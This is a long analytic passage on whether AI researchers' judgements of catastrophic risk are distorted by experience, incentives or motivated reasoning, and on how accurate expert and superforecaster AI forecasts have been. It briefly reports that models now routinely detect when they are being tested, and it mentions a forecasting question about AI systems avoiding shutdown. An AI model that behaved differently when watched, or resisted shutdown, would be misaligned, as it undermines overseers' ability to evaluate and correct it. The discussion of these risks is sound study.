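No published study appears to have tested whether AI staff underestimate rare failures, or followed the same people to see whether they worry less as they gain experience. How a company handles incidents is a poor substitute for such studies, because its staff may be much more or less worried than its official statements suggest.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Bengio recalls that his laboratory's weak systems made it hard to feel a threat, which fits the idea that experience makes researchers complacent. But frontier lab researchers seem to take the dangers of automated AI research more seriously than academics do, even though they work with the most capable models every day. They have also seen the most striking recent progress, however, and Hertwig and colleagues found that recent outcomes influence people most. Researchers who judge by recent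 experience would be calm in quiet years and alarmed in a year like 2026, so their level of concern would not be a reliable guide to the risk.

AI companies could fairly easily test their staff's judgement by asking engineers how often agents break a particular rule and comparing the answers with the logs. If they asked again after several quiet months in which the true rate had not changed, they would learn whether people's estimates fall just because nothing has happened lately. This would measure judgement about common faults rather than catastrophe, but a fall in estimates would be the first direct evidence that familiarity affects AI staff.

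### Assuming that things will go well

Rob Bensinger, who has long worked for a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, gives a related explanation of why the field has done little about the danger. He thinks few machine learning researchers have worked out reasons to expect a good outcome, and that many assume things will go well by default and nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise.

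Bensinger finds that researchers sound far less worried in public than they did in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. He thinks many of them are waiting for an unmistakable alarm that will never come, because early signs of danger can always be disputed. Each person also stays calm because everyone else looks calm. Researchers also treat future AI as one more ordinary system, but a harmless board-game program is reassuring only if later systems resemble it in the ways that matter.

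This is one observer's impression of a large field, and Bensinger presents it as a partial explanation. A reader of his essay suggested a different one, that many researchers distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so a number they enter in a survey may not reflect what they believe. If that is right, experience has not made them complacent, because the arguments would have been just as unpersuasive to them when they entered the field.

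The two explanations predict different reactions to the incidents of 2026. Researchers who were waiting for evidence should become more worried as it arrives, while those who assume all will be well should find reasons to treat each incident as normal. The lab employees who wrote that recent progress had shocked them look more like the first group, but they chose to speak out and may not be typical. Nobody has surveyed the same researchers before and after the incidents.

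Bensinger's claim is also partly about the burden of proof. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. If NASA had instead required proof that flying was safe, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch. When the default is to go ahead, an organisation can act complacently even though the people who know its systems best are worried.

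## Do professional incentives bend researchers' judgement?

NASA's managers, who were under pressure to keep launching, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle to be a thousand times lower than the agency's working engineers did. The managers may have believed their figure. People can reach a convenient conclusion without lying, by looking harder for faults in the evidence against it. AI researchers also have a lot to gain or lose from what others believe about the danger of their work, and critics accuse them both of exaggerating that danger and of understating it.

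### Why researchers might play the danger down

The most obvious pressure is money. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was hoping for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares would probably lose money if governments stopped companies from training stronger models. Competition adds to the pressure. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says it pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging.

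Companies may also want to avoid regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of refusing to back a California safety bill until lawmakers removed key provisions, and of abandoning promises to pause unsafe development. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, writes that AI companies are "endangering everyone to enrich themselves" and that Anthropic is the worst of them.

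Tegmark complains that Anthropic's executives warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors about their progress towards AI that improves itself. Incentives can change what people do without changing how dangerous they think their work is. Nolan quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, as saying that his colleagues there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He thought that staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, had not fully taken in what was at stake.

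If Coxon is right about Anthropic, the pressure there has mainly affected a different belief, that the company does more good by racing than by stopping. He says in Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped justify pushing ahead. An engineer's interests may therefore distort her view of competitors more than her view of AI.

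### Why they might play it up

Yann LeCun argues that the heads of frontier labs benefit from talking up the power of their products. A warning that a model could end the world also advertises how capable it is. In 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Strict rules may protect large companies because they can afford lawyers and safety audits that would ruin a small one.

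Critics of safety researchers argue that their jobs, status and funding depend on the risk being high. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build trustworthy AI, shows how much money is now available. Fortune (2025) reported LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. By September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had given it CAN$300 million, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio had changed his mind about the danger in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, so its funding can't have caused the change. But it would now be awkward for him to say the danger is small.

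Defenders of safety researchers reply that people with their skills could usually earn more by building AI. That is a good answer to the charge of greed, but a researcher who accepts a lower salary can still want the status of having predicted a disaster.

Ng suspects the companies of exaggerating the danger to bring in regulation, while the Future of Life Institute accuses one of them of weakening regulation. A company could do both by supporting rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Its lobbying record would be better evidence of this than its warnings, because the record shows which rules the company wanted.

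The two kinds of pressure can also act on the same employee. A lab benefits most if people believe that its models are both extremely powerful and firmly under control. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have said roughly this, claiming that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon's resignation was less reassuring. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The claim that a lab's product is extremely powerful might impress investors, but it's hard to see how the admission that nobody knows how to control it would.

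### Experts on chemicals and nuclear waste

Researchers have measured how experts' risk judgements vary by employer in fields older than AI. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed people about the risks of chemicals, mainly comparing 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. In a shorter version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic call this difference an affiliation bias. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that the employer caused the difference, although the name suggests it.

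Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people. If they trusted animal tests because they knew more about them, an unwelcome result should not have reversed the comparison. They might have had a scientific reason, since some chemicals cause cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in people, and industry toxicologists may have known more such cases. Still, the reversal makes bias more plausible, because we would expect it from people who examine bad news more critically than good news.

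The public leaned the other way. Laypeople had about as much confidence in animal studies as the toxicologists did, but trusted them much more when the studies found cancer. Most laypeople presumably had no financial stake in the answer, but they may have accepted the cancer findings more readily because these fitted what they already thought about chemicals, so someone with nothing to gain isn't necessarily impartial.

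Laypeople also made mistakes that toxicologists are trained to avoid. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. Many seemed to think of chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose. An industry toxicologist could lean towards her employer's view and still judge the risks of most chemicals more accurately than the residents did.

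Surveys in two other countries found similar differences among experts. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian replication by Slovic and colleagues, found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their affiliation, gender and worldview. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, again found that members in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. When the British toxicologists read summaries of animal studies, they disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were.

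When evidence is this ambiguous, other factors can influence researchers' judgement. Neil and colleagues call affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity", and *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideologies affect scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, an AI engineer's employer should have little influence on whether she thinks a training run has failed, because she will soon find out, but could have much more influence on her estimate of the chance of extinction.

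A larger study, *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Those at universities or in state and local governments tended to see greater risks than those at federal organisations, private research laboratories or business consultancies. The difference held regardless of research field, so it did not arise just because some employers hire more physicists than others. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the federal scientists were also among the less worried. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste, and people may come to share the outlook of the institution they work for.

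Risk judgements also differed by field, with life scientists seeing greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The people closest to the technology may have grown too fond of it, or they may have understood it better. Two groups that disagree about a risk can't both be right, but neither study can show which is further from the truth, because neither compares the experts' judgements with a known correct answer.

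### Whom do AI experts trust?

AI experts' views also differ by employer. In 2024, McClain and colleagues asked them how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

| Little or no confidence in | University experts | Company experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
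| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 points |

The question about government is a rough control. If company experts were simply more trusting people, they should have trusted the government more by a similar margin. That gap was much smaller, and McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' confidence in government as similar, so the groups seem to differ about companies in particular.

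The gap in trust between company experts and academics may reflect bias, since people like to think well of those who pay them. It may also be a selection effect, because an expert who distrusts companies is more likely to stay at a university. Company experts may know more, because they have seen careful testing that outsiders never hear about, while academics mostly read about the failures. The two groups may also have understood "U.S. companies" differently, since an engineer might think of her own conscientious team and a professor of the latest scandal. Academics have their own interests too, since they compete with companies for staff and computing power.

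Almost two in five experts who worked at companies lacked confidence in companies, despite their professional interests. One told Pew in an interview that they thought responsibility played too small a part in companies' decisions about what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

The split is over trust in companies, not over catastrophic risk. Industry and university researchers gave AI Impacts the same median estimate of extinction risk, and frontier lab interviewees seemed more worried than academics about automated AI research. So there is little sign that working in industry goes with lower estimates of risk, even though this is the question where we might most expect affiliation to bias judgement. But comparing employers can reveal only pressures that differ between them. If everyone who builds AI wants to believe the work is harmless, both groups' estimates could be too low by the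 same amount.

Researchers could separate these explanations better by surveying the same experts before and after they change jobs. They could also borrow the idea of the animal tests by describing one safety test to company and university experts, telling a random half of each group that the model passed and the other half that it failed, and asking how much the test proves. If company experts found the test more convincing than university experts did when the model passed, and less convincing when it failed, the difference would be hard to explain by general knowledge of such tests.

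### What a warning from inside is worth

People often give extra weight to testimony against interest, meaning a statement that could harm the speaker's own interests. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An employee with a stake in the system would call it safe 97% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were dangerous. For a disinterested expert, the figures are 90% and 20%. Each of them gives a warning whenever they don't call the system safe.

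If the employee says "safe", the listener compares 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for a dangerous system with 0.70 × 0.97 = 0.679 for a safe one. The new estimate is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.679), or about 24%. The same calculation gives the other results:

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Employee with a stake | Disinterested expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 30% | 30% |
| After hearing "safe" | 24% | 9% |
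| After hearing a warning | 81% | 77% |

The employee's reassurance is weak evidence of safety because she would probably give it even if the system were dangerous. Her warning is slightly stronger evidence of danger than the expert's, although she is much less reliable overall. She is ten times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one (30% against 3%), while the expert is eight times as likely (80% against 10%).

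This assumes that warning brings the employee no benefit. If warnings also advertise the product, staff might warn 20% of the time when the system is safe and 40% when it isn't. A warning would then raise the estimate only from 30% to 46%. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous has the opposite incentive. If she warns 97% of the time about dangerous systems and 70% of the time about safe ones, her warning raises the estimate from 30% to 37%, but her reassurance lowers it to 4%. Hubinger's opinion that current models pose little risk gains some weight because he works on the danger, but he also works for a company that sells the models.

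The example also assumes that the listener chose the employee and asked her. In practice, the public hears from whoever decides to speak. Suppose 100 employees with a stake independently decide whether to warn about a safe system, and each has a 3% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one warns is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A listener who learns that somebody at the company has warned the public should therefore raise their estimate of the probability of danger only from 30% to about 31%. Warnings from 30 of the 100 would be much stronger evidence.

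### Coxon, Robinson and the companies' replies

Coxon's resignation comes close to testimony against interest. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Stanciuc says Coxon was also leaving the industry.

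He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he was not completely disinterested. But he criticised both companies, and his shares would probably lose value if people acted on his warning. His post received over 115 million views, and some people value that kind of attention more than money, though he could hardly have counted on getting it.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The value of his testimony depends on what he was in a position to know. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. That fear is a forecast about how companies behave under pressure, which a business historian might make as well as someone who trains models. He had seen the models for himself, however, and he said it was now a daily fact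 that they detect when someone is testing them.

Coxon could also observe what his colleagues believed. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, both confirmed this part of his account. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if Marks is right, a financial stake does not simply make people calmer. But this was one employee's impression, and he was speaking for himself.

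David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, had a different kind of knowledge. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also argued that the company had thrived by trial and error, but that the inevitable failures were becoming more serious as the technology grew more capable.

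In Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. He did not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, and his essay described them as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He has first-hand evidence of how the company prepares a launch, and probably knows more about this than most engineers who train its models. His evidence is less informative about whether future models will escape control.

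OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press about Coxon, but that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A careless company would say much the same as a careful one, so these statements deserve about as much weight as the employee's "safe" in the example.

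Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are more informative. Both companies took steps to pause training after that summer's incidents, according to Nolan. But OpenAI also said that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A short pause during a race sets a company back far less than a long one, so it is weaker evidence of caution.

People who leave a company still have incentives. Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. He no longer works for a company that benefits when people feel reassured about AI, but METR matters more if people believe that AI companies need watching.

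### Bengio on his own motives

In Bengio (2026), *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio writes that he ignored the danger for so long and minimised colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He doesn't cite money as a reason. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time.

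This pressure would affect a professor as much as an engineer at a company, so comparing researchers by employer would not reveal it. It can also be painful to resist. Bengio told TIME that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He needed all winter and much of the spring after ChatGPT's release to begin to adjust.

A more innocent explanation is that his laboratory's early systems were weak. In his 2023 essay, he called it "wrong and short-sighted" to have ignored the harmful uses of his research, but a person could make that mistake without wanting to be deceived. Weak systems and a love of the work would both have kept him calm, and even he may not know how much each contributed.

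Bengio addressed the later account to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work, and urged those who care about safety to leave frontier companies. A confession makes that appeal more persuasive, though it also goes against his interest, because few eminent scientists want to admit that they fooled themselves for years. His account is good reason to think that such self-deception happens among AI researchers, but one person's memory can't show how common it is.

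### Do the stories cancel out?

People who distrust explanations based on incentives point out that anyone can come up with one for either view. A researcher can be accused of protecting her shares if she says AI is safe, and of advertising the product or looking for a grant if she says it is dangerous. An explanation that fits whatever she says gives no reason to believe or disbelieve her. We could also tell the same stories about nuclear war or climate change without learning anything about those dangers.

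This objection works against vague accusations, but claims about incentives can be specific enough to test. If shares make people complacent, staff should worry less as they acquire more of them, and Marks's remark about senior employees counts against that. If warnings are marketing, people should stop warning when it harms their own interests, and Coxon didn't. The toxicologists' changing trust in animal tests is more persuasive than a general suspicion of industry because its specific pattern is hard to explain by knowledge alone.

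Opposite incentives would cancel out only if they were equally strong, and nobody has measured their strength among AI researchers. They may also affect different people. Owning company shares might make an engineer too calm while the hope of recognition makes a safety researcher too worried, and averaging their estimates would give the right answer only by luck.

Another objection is that a motive can't refute an argument. This is right when others can check the argument's premises. If someone gives reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power, we can examine those reasons whoever paid for them, and learning that the author works for a charity concerned about AI doesn't change how likely the premises are to be true. But when an engineer says only that catastrophe seems absurd to her, or a safety researcher says only that it feels likely, we have no premises to examine and must ask how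 reliable the person is. Evidence of a strong motive then weakens the support the intuition provides, as McPherson's test allows, though it doesn't make the opposite intuition true.

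## Whose forecasts about AI have been more accurate?

A forecaster's record can show how reliable they are without anyone guessing at their motives. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but since 2016 researchers have collected many shorter-range forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Quite a few of these can now be checked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

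The most thorough comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions that would take decades to resolve, it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

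A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Catastrophe means AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
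| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

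*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds. Readers who commented on the announcement point out that the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took such dangers most seriously. The institute identified experts by their publications and work history, so an "AI expert" in the tournament may never have trained a model.

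### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

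| Probability given to what happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasting researchers often score such forecasts with one of two penalties. If someone gives an event the probability *p* and it happens, the squared error is (1 − *p*)² and the logarithmic penalty is −ln *p*. Lower is better for both, and someone who was certain of the event would get 0. For the olympiad, the penalties are:

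| | Probability | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.914² = 0.835 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.977² = 0.955 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.5² = 0.25 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |

The superforecasters' squared error is only 14% larger than the experts', but their logarithmic penalty is 54% larger. Squared error can't exceed 1, so both forecasts score close to the worst possible. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and compares forecasts by the ratio of their probabilities, which makes it more useful for judging forecasts of unlikely events. The experts gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had thought both groups equally trustworthy about AI, and knew only this result, could reasonably become 79% confident that the experts are more trustworthy.

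Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But multiplying them is valid only if the results were independent, and better language models raised all four. The experts' advantage is therefore much less certain than this figure suggests, and a forecast of 8.6% for something that happened is not a good one.

The tournament also shows why accurate forecasts of AI progress may not reflect an understanding of AI. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology too, but there the experts were less accurate. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32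 million. The total was 0.01 million. If experts in any technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, their accuracy will depend largely on whether it does.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This is strong evidence that laypeople are poor forecasters of technology and world events. However, these scores cover every subject in the tournament, so they don't show how far behind the public group was on AI.

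Individual participants, expert or not, also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suited both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

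### Did the better forecasters fear AI less?

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on any long-term risk. So neither the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks nor the superforecasters' reputation for accuracy shows whether to trust the experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. However, the test was weak because most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, so it could have missed a connection between forecasting AI well and judging its dangers well.

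Another measure seemed to favour the less worried participants. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known each other's views.

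A commenter on the announcement countered that several forecasters and groups with outstanding records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted sharing those higher estimates and having noticed only a handful of such cases.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

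By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

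Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also didn't disagree mainly about the near future. The institute asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, would find that AI systems could act on their own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

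That is a small change, but some questions mattered more to individuals. For at least half of each group, the institute found a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In the institute's example, a concerned person initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't.

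The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and about whether AI would kill everyone. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what had happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more.

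These are differences in how people reason about anything unprecedented, and years of training models would not obviously settle them. The project also can't show how such experience affects people, since both sides included experts and the institute chose participants because they disagreed.

### How well do researchers know their own field?

The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record of forecasts by people who publish on machine learning. AI Impacts asked them about risk and about when AI would reach milestones such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of these milestones.

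The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Alexander counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late. They expected AI to write good history essays in 2023, the year he judged that it could. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

In summer 2022, AI Impacts asked a new sample of researchers the same questions. This time nine milestones arrived before the researchers' median date and none after it, and researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five of the milestones, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Others had already been reached before the survey. For example, researchers expected an AI to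 beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

The timing of Alexander's grading partly explains this one-sided result. Most of the 2022 forecasts were for 2025 or later, so in 2023 those milestones could only have arrived early or not arrived yet. But timing can't fully explain the result. Even if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving so soon, we would expect about three early arrivals, not eight. ChatGPT achieved several at once, which makes a cluster of surprises more likely, but the researchers were also wrong about things that had already happened.

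Alexander suspects that many researchers gave whatever delay sounded right for a hard task. People who always say "about six years" will look prescient in one survey and badly wrong in the next. The answers partly fit this. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's predicted date became three years later. It would have become six years later if researchers had always given the same delay, and it would not have changed if they had kept to their original dates. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

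Few researchers work on all of poker, laundry and history essays, so these forecasts mostly test general knowledge of the field, not hands-on experience with each task. By 2023 researchers' forecasts had become bolder. Grace and colleagues found that researchers saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. The last seems to have happened early, since AI agents were running their own training experiments by 2026.

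Some evidence suggests that researchers learn from such surprises. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised contests to forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, and superforecasters underestimated progress most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is what we would expect if researchers pay closer attention to feedback about their own field.

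*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the contests, that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. But it quotes Steinhardt only as saying that progress was faster than forecasters expected, which doesn't show that experts did worse.

### The expert panel's forecasts

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

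A reader's comment explains why this was less dramatic than it sounds. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A forecaster who looked only at the best single score would have missed that a model could soon solve five. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but on such a small test, solving a few more problems can raise the score a lot.

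In Wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model managed 1.5-hour tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two more than seven months before the end of 2026.

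The three groups' forecasts were too close for this result to distinguish much between them, but it suggests that superforecasters no longer lag behind experts. Superforecasters named an earlier year than experts for eight-hour tasks, and over the preceding nine months they had raised their forecast of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. People without special knowledge of AI can correct a bad forecast after seeing enough results, although the superforecasters took several years to do so.

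### Forecasts for 2025

Another group made forecasts that came due within a year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes the survey that collected them, which 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the results. AI Digest had recruited most respondents through its newsletter and social media. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

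| | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
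| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the others were close, except the one for Cybench. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so the FrontierMath question was easier for people who answered afterwards.

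These forecasters were much more worried than most AI researchers, and they were good at predicting what AI would soon be able to do. That is evidence against the idea that people worry about catastrophe because they don't know how AI is developing. But the survey had no comparison group of less worried people, who might have done just as well.

The forecasters did worse on how the world would respond to AI. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, while public concern barely rose. Epoch AI thinks good data to extrapolate from was scarcer on these questions. An engineer probably has no advantage here, since knowing how a model works doesn't help predict how many companies will pay for it or how many voters will worry about it.

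### Eighteen months of underestimates

The widest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which checks forecasts by four groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

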